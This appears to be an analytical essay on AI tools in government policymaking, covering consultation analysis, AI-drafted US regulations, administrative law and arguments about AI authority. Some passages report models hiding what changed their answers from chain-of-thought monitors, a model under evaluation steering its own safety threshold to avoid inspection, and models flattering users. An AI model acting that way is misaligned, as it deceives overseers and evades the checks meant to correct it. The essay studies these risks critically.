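There is better evidence for forecasting tools, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were close to professional forecasters in accuracy on ordinary questions, though the evidence on conditional questions was older and less favourable. A water department could now reasonably ask such a system whether its reservoir will fall below 40% by September, and keep a record of how accurate the system's forecasts are.

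A good forecasting record is less helpful for choosing between policies. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that water use will fall if a city council adopts a tariff, and a 40% chance if it does not. If the council adopts the tariff, the city can check only the first forecast. It cannot find out whether the 30-point difference, which was the reason for adopting the tariff, was accurate. The city could test that difference by introducing the tariff in randomly chosen districts and asking the system for forecasts for districts with and without it, though this would take longer.

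### The case for using them

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) begins her case for AI tools by describing how badly people often make policy without them. She writes that, as a government official, she more than once watched four men from the same school produce a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. She says most failures, including a £3.7 billion probation reform, happened because nobody asked questions that would have exposed the flaws.

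One of Gilbert's examples is a 2022 instruction telling prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said softer language had damaged public confidence, but she found no polling on whether the public cared. The people responsible had apparently not read decades of research on how labels affect former prisoners. Gilbert admits that no clear causal study shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending, but she objects that nobody weighed the evidence.

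If an AI tool found and summarised this research in a few minutes, ignoring it would be harder to justify. But Gilbert also describes ministers who arrive with a confident view that nobody in the room has the standing or incentive to correct. A literature search does little to change such a view, so the tools are likely to help more when evidence is hard to find than when it is unwelcome. A junior official may, however, find it easier to pass on an objection from a tool than to raise her own.

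Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, recommends that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, focus on AI tools that help people manage those risks. It argues that people handle new dangers better when they can see them coming and coordinate a response, and that AI could help with forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and checking that countries keep to treaties. In its view, developers can make particular tools arrive sooner by collecting the right data, building software around existing models and preparing institutions to use them. Even a few months could matter if AI is advancing quickly, because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it protects against. One group can often do this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology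 may require wide agreement.

Forecasting has progressed rapidly since then, which supports the claim that useful tools were within reach but doesn't show that deliberate efforts made them arrive sooner. Forethought accepts that the market will produce many such tools anyway, and warns that tools for coordination could help a small group keep power over everyone else, or commit people to choices before they understand them. For governments, the least certain step is turning better information into better decisions, as Gilbert's own examples show.

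One objection to the idea that these tools only inform decisions is that selecting and summarising the evidence already influences the result. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use a filter for important decisions, it becomes part of how they decide. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), describes the planning tool PlanAI as impartial because it makes no recommendations and does not weigh people's views. But some of PlanAI's early reports did not separate issues that many people had raised from those that few had, so readers could easily give both the same weight.

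Human analysts also choose what to include, and they usually base their themes on a sample of responses, whereas Consult uses all the responses available. Staff in Scotland thought the tool reduced their own bias. So the fact that AI tools leave things out does not show that they are worse than the old process. But a fault in a shared tool could affect hundreds of consultations a year, rather than only those one analyst works on. Officials who use such a tool should publish and take responsibility for its list of themes, and let outsiders search the original responses where privacy allows.

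### Time saved and better policy

There is good evidence that these tools save time on sorting. In DSIT's early test, Consult took three minutes and people took six hours. In PlanAI's first trial, analysis that had taken about 18.5 hours took 16 minutes, and five other planning authorities reported savings of around 90%. But these figures cover only part of the job. MHCLG notes that removing personal details, formatting data and repeating the analysis took some authorities two to three weeks. Staff in Greenwich found that the tool had linked some comments to the wrong policies. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of respondents chose not to have AI summarise their views, so officers read those responses themselves.

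There is much less evidence that the tools lead to better policy. Scottish staff said that Consult left them more time to think about what the responses meant, but only a handful of people took part in those interviews and surveys. None of the Consult evaluations compared the policies that officials wrote with and without the tool. The government said Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. Any improvement in policy will depend largely on whether departments spend the saved hours on difficult responses or employ fewer analysts instead.

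The UK government has a good opportunity to test how its AI tool for analysing consultation responses affects the reports teams produce. Demand for the tool exceeds capacity, so departments have to join a waiting list (UK government, *Consult*, 2026). The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027. If the Incubator chose at random which teams got access first, independent reviewers could compare their reports with those of the teams still waiting, without knowing who had used the tool. They could check whether each report dealt with serious objections that only a few people had raised, and whether those objections changed the final policy.

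## The law on delegating to experts, applied to AI-drafted regulations

Legislators have long relied on experts whose work they cannot fully check, much as a councillor might rely on an AI tool. Members of Congress do not know how strong a seat belt or how thick a gas pipeline's walls should be, so they create agencies that do, such as the Department of Transportation (DOT), and let them write regulations that bind everyone. An agency usually knows more than the legislators who created it and the judges who review its work. It may also want something different, for example because the industry it regulates has won it over. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that people who hand decisions to AI face the same two problems and can learn from how American law deals with them.

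### How American law controls expert agencies

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. This test, which the Supreme Court set in 1928, is easy to pass. The Court struck down two delegations in 1935 and upheld nearly every one it considered over the next ninety years. Under the more demanding major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted that power. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

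The head of an agency can delegate decisions to staff, but generally needs permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state regulators make decisions that Congress had given to the commission. The commission could take outside advice but could not merely "rubber-stamp" it. This ruling is probably the closest existing law comes to addressing when help with analysis becomes delegation.

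The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies make most rules. Under its notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. Courts expect agencies to take this procedure seriously. In 1977 an appeals court in New York refused to enforce a federal rule on smoked fish because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the scientific data behind it and had not answered an objection from whitefish smokers, a small trade, that the required heat would ruin their product.

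The APA also tells courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges do this through "hard look" review, checking whether the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives, and gave reasons that connect them to its choice. The DOT's highway safety agency lost the leading case in 1983. It had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then learned that they planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that drivers could easily detach most of these belts. The agency concluded that the requirement might do little good and repealed it. The Supreme Court made the agency reconsider because it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags, an omission the judges could notice without technical expertise.

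An agency also has to defend a rule on the grounds it gave when it acted. If the DOT repeals a lighting standard because it believes the lights prevent no crashes, its lawyers cannot defend the repeal in court by arguing that the lights cost too much. Caputo cites SEC v. Chenery, a 1947 Supreme Court decision, for this requirement, which the Court had already stated in a 1943 decision in the same dispute.

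Until 2024, judges also deferred to agencies on questions of law, accepting any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute under the Chevron doctrine. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright v. Raimondo. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still leave agencies considerable freedom on facts and policy.

### Caputo's five lessons

Caputo writes about using AI systems to help decide how to govern AI, but most of his argument applies to other areas of policy too.

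His first lesson is that people can delegate to an expert they don't fully understand and still keep it in check. Too much interference wastes the expert's knowledge, while too little lets the expert pursue its own goals, and the dispute over Chevron was about how much is right. The second is that a delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and that some matters may be too important to delegate. The third is that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding, as it did in the airbag case. The fourth is that public participation makes decisions better and more legitimate, partly because the people affected often know things the experts don't. The fifth is that relying on someone more competent isn't always a bad idea. Congress would have to rebuild itself completely to do the work of its agencies, and it would then be worse at representing voters.

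History only partly supports the first lesson. Courts spent most of a century adjusting these doctrines while officials did not become dramatically more capable, but AI developers release stronger models every few months. Caputo thinks progress could also help, because better techniques might let people understand an AI system better than they have ever understood an official.

One of Caputo's examples is setting risk thresholds. An AI company has to decide how capable a model must be before it needs a comprehensive safety evaluation, which requires knowledge of fields from biology to cybersecurity. Caputo thinks the company could reasonably delegate this work to an AI system if it gave the system clear guidance and made it follow a set procedure. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. Elsewhere, however, he lists critical risk thresholds among the things that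 people may need to design themselves, or at least supervise closely.

The two passages are consistent if the AI system does the research and people decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a company will fully evaluate any model that scores above some mark on a biology test. An AI system estimates that a mark of 50% would miss one in 20 dangerous models, and that a mark of 40% would miss one in 100 but require three times as many evaluations. A manager who sees both estimates can decide whether the added safety justifies the extra evaluations. If she sees only a recommended mark of 50%, she is approving a judgement about acceptable risk without seeing it.

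The AI system that recommends the threshold may also be the model that the company will evaluate, or one closely related to it. If that model has goals its developers did not intend, a high threshold could help it avoid inspection. Legislators would be wary of letting an agency decide when its own auditors may visit, and Caputo's procedural checks would need to deal with the same conflict of interest.

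### Officials can lose their jobs

A congressional committee can summon officials, question them under oath and press them when they avoid answering. Their superiors can dismiss them, and a court can punish them for lying. Officials know this, so they have a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. A department can stop using a language model, and the developer can retrain it, but neither prospect acts as a deterrent when the model writes a draft.

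Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that agencies manage language models much as they manage junior employees, who are also useful and fallible. He acknowledges that models lack a human worker's judgement, understanding of context and professional accountability, so he says agency staff must review everything a model produces, and an agency should use models only for as much work as its staff have time to check. This makes the reviewer responsible for mistakes, but punishing her for missing one does little good if she had no realistic chance of finding it.

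But staff can test a model in ways that no official would tolerate. They can ask it the same question fifty times, or change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the conclusion changes. Ascher recommends repeating questions, and also suggests having a model summarise the comments on an old rule and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis. These tests are valuable, though repetition won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

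AI models are easier to test than agency officials but harder to hold to account. American administrative law, however, relies heavily on accountability and has few rules about testing the people who write regulations.

### Whether a model's reasons are real

Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons, as agencies must. He hopes two techniques could make these reasons more reliable than an official's: interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

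The evidence for this hope is mixed. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the model argued for its new answer without disclosing that the hint had changed it.

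Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported more encouraging results in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was so hard that models had to write out their steps, they were much less able to hide what they were doing. A model's written calculation of how often pipelines fail might therefore be fairly informative, but its explanation of why it favours repealing a pipeline rule might not be. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But in August 2026 a University of Florida specialist still said that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions (Lee 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*).

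Something like the hint experiment could happen in an agency. If a prompt mentions that the secretary wants to repeal a rule, the model may recommend repeal and give only technical reasons. Ascher warns that models tend to give users the answers they want and will produce weak but presentable arguments on request. He recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output also see the prompts behind it.

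People invent reasons too, and courts rarely try to find out what an official was actually thinking. Under Chenery, courts judge an agency's decision by the grounds it gave at the time, so "actual reasons" usually means the reasons on the record. A rare exception came in 2019, after the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but internal records showed that the secretary had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court called the explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back.

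When an agency drafts a rule with AI, the prompts are the records most likely to show whether it made its decision first and found reasons afterward. "What does the evidence suggest we do about this rule?" and "Write a justification for repealing this rule" could produce nearly identical documents. Chenery stops lawyers from supplying new reasons once a case reaches court, but it does much less to stop an agency from having a model write them the day before publication, because those reasons are formally the agency's own by the time a court reviews the rule.

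In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk, asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The prompt came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Without the prompt, a judge who saw a list of cancelled grants, each with a short reason, could not have known how little thought had gone into the decisions.

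Similar prompts might not survive at the DOT. Its AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, calls for prompts and outputs to be deleted automatically after seven days (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Staff must first move anything that counts as an official record into a proper filing system. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results as records if they rely on them for decisions. A prompt that shaped a rule should therefore survive, but only if the person who typed it realises within a week that it mattered, even though a lawsuit over the rule might come a year later.

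### Using AI to choose rules for repeal

DOGE also wanted AI to help repeal regulations. It built a tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required, according to a July 2025 presentation described in The Washington Post's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. DOGE expected to cut about 100,000 of them, with the tool doing most of the work and staff giving some feedback. It hoped to finish by January 2026 and save 93% of the working hours, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment.

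The presentation claimed that the tool had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. Five lawyers working on nothing else for ten eight-hour days would have had about 22 minutes for each section. That may be enough time to confirm that a section refers to a programme that no longer exists, but probably not to find out who still relies on the section and what would happen to them without it.

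The test DOGE chose is also a weak basis for repeal. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, so many useful rules are not "required by law". An agency generally has to follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, and the airbag case shows that courts also expect a good explanation for a repeal. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful, and to skip notice and comment where an exception in the APA allowed it. If an agency skipped notice and comment for rules that an AI tool had wrongly identified as unlawful, the public would have no chance to point out the mistake before the repeal took effect.

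A later tool, SweetREX, would cover almost the whole process. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the plan, its design would let it pick rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would choose how much human oversight to apply. Public Citizen describes the tool as still in development in August 2025, but a contributor to Notice & Comment writes of its use at HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The contributor also points out that private contractors develop many of the government's AI systems, and that the government often buys them quickly, without thoroughly checking how they work. An agency could then find it hard to explain its own tool to a court. According to Ascher, the Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies rules for repeal and drafts the documents.

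A May 2023 report prepared for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, offered a more cautious model. It considered how AI could help agencies review their existing rules, and suggested looking for rules that are outdated or redundant, contain typing errors or wrong cross-references, or need clarification. A clerk can check a cross-reference in a minute, and correcting it takes nothing away from anyone. Checking a claim that a rule is redundant is much harder, because the reviewer has to look for everything the rule still does. A Public Citizen memo notes that ACUS has also advised agencies to consider being open about their AI systems, partly so that others can review decisions based on them.

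### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation was planning to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's language model. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

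The strongest argument for the plan is speed. Complex regulations can take years, and if a safety rule would prevent deaths, issuing it sooner would prevent more of them.

But the claimed 80% to 90% is a poor guide to how much time the department would save. Suppose staff need 1,000 hours to write a proposed rule, and Gemini does 90% of that work instantly. The staff still have 100 hours of work left. If checking Gemini's part takes half as long as writing it would have, that adds 450 hours. The total saving is then 45%. As in the rebate office, a manager in a hurry would try to make up the difference by cutting back on checking.

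Some parts of a draft are much harder to check than others. Ascher gives the example of a lawyer who can check whether a rule agrees with one court decision, but would struggle to confirm a model's claim that the rule agrees with every relevant decision. He argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. Checking matters more since Loper Bright, because courts will no longer accept an agency's mistaken reading of a statute just because it was reasonable.

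Several DOT employees objected, telling ProPublica that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits or even deaths. One thought the staff's job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department would need its staff to catch Gemini's mistakes, but it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump's return to office. Neither the department nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's request for comment. Two administration technology officials doubted that the DOT was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim marketing.

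The demonstration suggests how the plan would fare under the doctrines. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and received something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. Keywords also fall well short of an intelligible principle. They identify the rule's subject, but not what the rule should achieve or what costs are acceptable, so the model has to fill these in. In Caputo's terms, the department would be delegating without limiting the purpose.

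The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of DOT rules "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain its reasons and answer comments, so judges look there first. The department's highway safety agency lost the airbag case because of gaps in its explanation. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that courts often check final rules in detail for errors of fact or logic.

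A model could help a good deal here if staff instead used it to argue against a proposal and look for weaknesses, as Ascher recommends. If staff in 1981 could have asked a present-day model for alternatives to repealing the standard, it would very likely have suggested requiring airbags. A department could have Gemini critique every draft its staff wrote, at little cost and with little risk, since staff can judge each objection for themselves.

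### Who reads the comments

Agencies also use AI to review public comments on proposed rules. The DOT uses AI agents to sort comments and detect whether they are favourable, according to Lee. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand. Software does the same work faster, so it would be odd to object just because an agency uses it.

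A sentiment label, though, would have been little use in the smoked fish case, because the agency had to respond to a specific fact about whitefish however many people opposed the rule. Ascher doubts that agencies can yet check whether a model has found every significant comment without reading the comments. He suggests that officials choose some comments they consider significant and check whether the model's summary covers them. A random sample could easily contain no significant comments.

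Using AI throughout a rulemaking could make the process look better than it is. A contributor to Notice & Comment imagines that HUD uses AI to draft a proposed repeal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might get a more detailed proposal and more individual replies than usual. But the comment procedure exists so that officials can learn from the comments and change the rule. If the model answers every objection and no official thinks about any of them, someone who wrote about her own housing would have less influence on the rule, even though she received a courteous answer to each of her points.

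### What courts could catch

The DOT's August 2026 policy on its staff's use of AI requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. This requirement is sensible and would help the department argue in court that its officials made the decision. However, the policy does not specify how much time the employee should have or what counts as validation. The policy itself may have been reviewed hastily, since it still gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026".

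The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), updated in October, gives the public some information about these tools. To challenge a particular rule, however, people would need to know which parts a model wrote and what staff asked it to do. Lawyers are still debating whether the APA requires agencies to disclose this, as a contributor to Notice & Comment explains. The smoked fish case suggests that agencies must disclose it at least when they rely on a model's output as evidence, such as an estimate of how many crashes a rule would prevent. It is less clear whether they must do so when a model only drafts the text. Freedom-of-information requests are another route, but the law firm Mintz (2025) describes a complaint that agencies had failed to answer such requests about AI.

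Former federal officials quoted by Lee in August 2026 warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, similarly told Government Executive that a court might struggle to tell whether an agency had reasoned properly if part of the reasoning took place inside a "black box". This is a serious problem when a model calculates a rule's benefits, but it may be less serious than she suggests when a model drafts the text, because judges don't examine the private thinking of a lawyer who writes a preamble. If an official understands the draft, agrees with its reasons and can point to the evidence, the rule should have a good chance in court whoever wrote it.

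The greater danger may be that courts uphold rules that nobody in the agency has thought through. In hard-look review, courts mostly examine documents, and this has worked fairly well partly because a convincing 300-page explanation was difficult to write. Having to explain why they rejected airbags would have made staff think about them. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A language model can produce an explanation that covers every alternative and answers every comment, even if the official who signs it made up her mind beforehand and read only the summary. A judge would see a better-reasoned rule than staff used to write, and would have little way of finding out that the reasoning had played no part in the decision.

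## Whether the better decision-maker should govern

If an official only signs what a model has written, a sceptic could ask why she should keep the decision at all. The argument for letting AI decide has three premises:

1. Some political questions have better and worse answers.
2. AI will find the better answers more reliably than people do.
3. Whoever finds the better answers more reliably should decide.

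People have long made the same argument against democracy, with experts in place of AI. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012), many democrats reply that political questions are matters of preference, or that no small group knows the answers better than everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and rejects the third premise instead.

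The first premise is hard to deny. A water tariff that raises enough money to repair the mains is better than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The argument doesn't apply to questions with no better answer, which may include whether a city should compare water use by household or by person. The second premise needs evidence.

### What the bail studies found

In New York City, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail by predicting whether he would come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning algorithm. The data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases that involved a release decision. In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail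 up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

These estimates are difficult to make because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Suppose judges release 20-year-olds only when a relative comes to the hearing, and the records don't mention relatives. Nearly all the 20-year-olds they release return for trial. An algorithm trained on these records would rate 20-year-olds as low-risk and would also release the ones who have nobody to remind them of the date.

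Cases reach New York's judges almost at random, so researchers can estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 80, and 12 miss court. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 18 and 28 would have missed court, depending on how many of the ten she jailed would have done so. The same range should hold for the strict judge's defendants, so between 6 and 16 of the 20 people she jailed would have missed court.

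A judge who seems to predict badly may have a different goal, such as sparing young defendants from jail. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for this. If a judge jails one group of defendants, of whom at most 30% would have missed court, and releases another group of the same age and race, of whom 40% do miss court, no opinion about how bad jail is could justify both choices. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies the test to the 25 judges with the most cases. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, mostly by treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

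The test still assumes that researchers know which characteristics affect how reluctant a judge is to jail someone. If parents of young children miss court more often and a judge knowingly releases them out of mercy, she will appear to have misjudged their risk. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its courts today.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who had an algorithm's advice. They found that 90% of the judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. The misconduct rate among the people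 they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant facts that it lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem or could afford bail.

Other results are less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised trial that an algorithm's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment when courts used risk scores in sentencing. Judges departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other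 goals.

The second premise has good support for one kind of prediction in some courts. Stronger AI systems may well extend that support to other predictions, but bail is an unusually easy case. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, the outcome is usually known within months, and there are hundreds of thousands of earlier cases to learn from. A city, by contrast, might introduce a new water tariff once in ten years, and people might still disagree about its results more than ten years later.

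### Someone has to choose the objective

Kleinberg and colleagues' two headline figures are for alternative uses of the same algorithm. A city could use it to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, but it could not determine which to prefer from data alone, however much it collected.

The choice affects individual cases too. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have come back to court, and R the harm of releasing someone who doesn't. If p is the chance that a defendant misses court, jailing him does less expected harm when pR > (1 − p)J, or

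p > J / (J + R)

Someone who considers wrongful jailing four times as bad as a missed court date would jail only defendants whose risk of missing court is above 80%, while someone with the opposite priorities would jail everyone above 20%. They would disagree about a defendant with a 50% risk even if they both trusted the algorithm completely.

A recommendation to "detain" contains a view about acceptable risk as well as a forecast. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes evidence from Kentucky that adding recommendations to risk scores changed judges' bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same, so whoever set the threshold for those recommendations influenced who went to jail.

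A defender of the argument could propose that people choose the objective and leave the rest to AI. This would work reasonably well for bail, where a legislature could debate the threshold and write it into law. It is much harder for housing or schools, because people often discover what they care about only when they see what a policy does to them. An AI system could ask millions of people what they want, and would probably do it better than a consultation. But if they want incompatible things, someone still has to decide whose wishes to favour. The second premise can be true only relative to an objective somebody has already chosen.

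### Why knowing best is not enough

Even if everyone agreed on the objective and an AI system was clearly the best at achieving it, Estlund would still deny that it should decide. The economist Bryan Caplan thought economists should have more say over policy because they understand it better. In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know more should therefore have power. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of the writer's sister-in-law, a dietitian, who knows better than he does what he should eat but has no right to order his dinner.

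A person can ask an expert to plan his meals, but Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that politics is different because most people never consented to the government that rules them. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepts that a boss can be legitimate. But the justification has to be one that all reasonable citizens could accept, and some could reasonably doubt that economists or graduates know best. A reasonable citizen could likewise suspect that the company that trained an AI system had shaped it to serve the company's interests, or that the tests had missed something. Even if she were wrong, the system's actual abilities wouldn't give her a reason she could accept for letting it govern.

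Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that "because I know best" answers Estlund's question better than "because there are more of us". He is right that majority rule needs a justification, but it has one that doesn't require anybody to be superior. It gives each person an equal say in rules that bind them all.

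*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on the blog Bet On It, approvingly describes a different argument from the philosopher Jason Brennan. Epistocrats can argue that ignorant and irrational voters have no right to power over others, without claiming that knowledge entitles anyone to power. Even if this is correct, it doesn't show who should have the power instead, just as removing a drunk juror from a trial doesn't entitle the cleverest person in the room to decide the verdict.

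Joseph Raz's theory of authority probably comes closest to explaining how making better decisions could give someone the right to govern. Rost (2026) explains in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that, for Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A resident who wants clean water at a fair price might do better by following an AI system's rules than her own judgement. She would need some way to judge the system's record, even if she didn't understand its reasoning.

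### Algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that understanding matters more than having the better decision-maker. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. This can happen without machines seizing power, and officials may still sign every decision.

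Danaher separates two concerns that are often confused. The first is hiddenness, which is mainly about privacy: governments or companies collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. The second is opacity, when people can't follow the reasoning behind a decision. Better privacy law would not help a taxpayer who knows which records the revenue office holds on her, and has agreed to it, but doesn't know why its software selected her for an audit.

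Danaher argues that people must be able to understand a procedure and take part in it for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. One of his examples is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher expects government to change in a similar way, through a series of improvements that each seem sensible at the time.

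He thinks that because the state can force the taxpayer to pay, she should be able to examine and challenge the factors the software uses, though not every detail of the calculation. Knowing that it looks for likely tax evaders isn't enough. This is a demanding standard that much of government already fails. Few people, for example, could explain their own country's tax code. A more modest standard seems right: she or someone acting for her should be able to find out what counted against her and dispute it.

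Danaher was writing mainly about data-mining programs, whose results even their programmers often could not fully explain. A language model can explain any decision in plain words to anyone who asks, which would largely solve the problem if its explanations were reliable. But the experiments with hinted answers showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer. Danaher also considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to interpret official algorithms. He notes that when people and computers played chess in teams, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. A citizen with an excellent assistant might likewise do best to accept whatever it told her, which would bring her no closer to taking part in the decision.

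### The record of human government

All these objections would be more persuasive if present governments were open and fair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of release decisions rather than differences in the risk of misconduct. Nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning directly either. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it can rely on them to be biased in its favour.

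Programmers can build bias into software too, but a government can test an algorithm on thousands of past cases before anyone goes to jail because of it. Its ability to do so depends partly on which software it buys. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, when sentencing, as long as they were warned about its limits. The developer of COMPAS kept its workings secret. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand if they were allowed to see it, and cites research in which it did no better than untrained volunteers. A government can avoid this secrecy by refusing to buy such software, but that won't help if an AI system's reasoning is too complex for anyone to follow.

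Results also matter a great deal to the people who suffer from bad decisions. If Kleinberg and colleagues' higher estimate is right, a city that jails 1,000 defendants could jail 581 without increasing crime. The other 419 might lose jobs or homes while jailed awaiting trial, and it would be hard to justify this to them as a way to let people keep taking part in public decisions.

This is a strong argument for using the algorithm, but a weaker one for giving an algorithm authority of its own, because an elected legislature could adopt the bail rule and take responsibility for it. Results also can't be all that matters. Danaher observes that if they were, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Somebody also has to measure the results. Rost calls the appeal to outcomes the strongest case for AI government, but thinks it fails if only the AI system can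 tell whether the measures of success are any good.

### A mandate that voters can revoke

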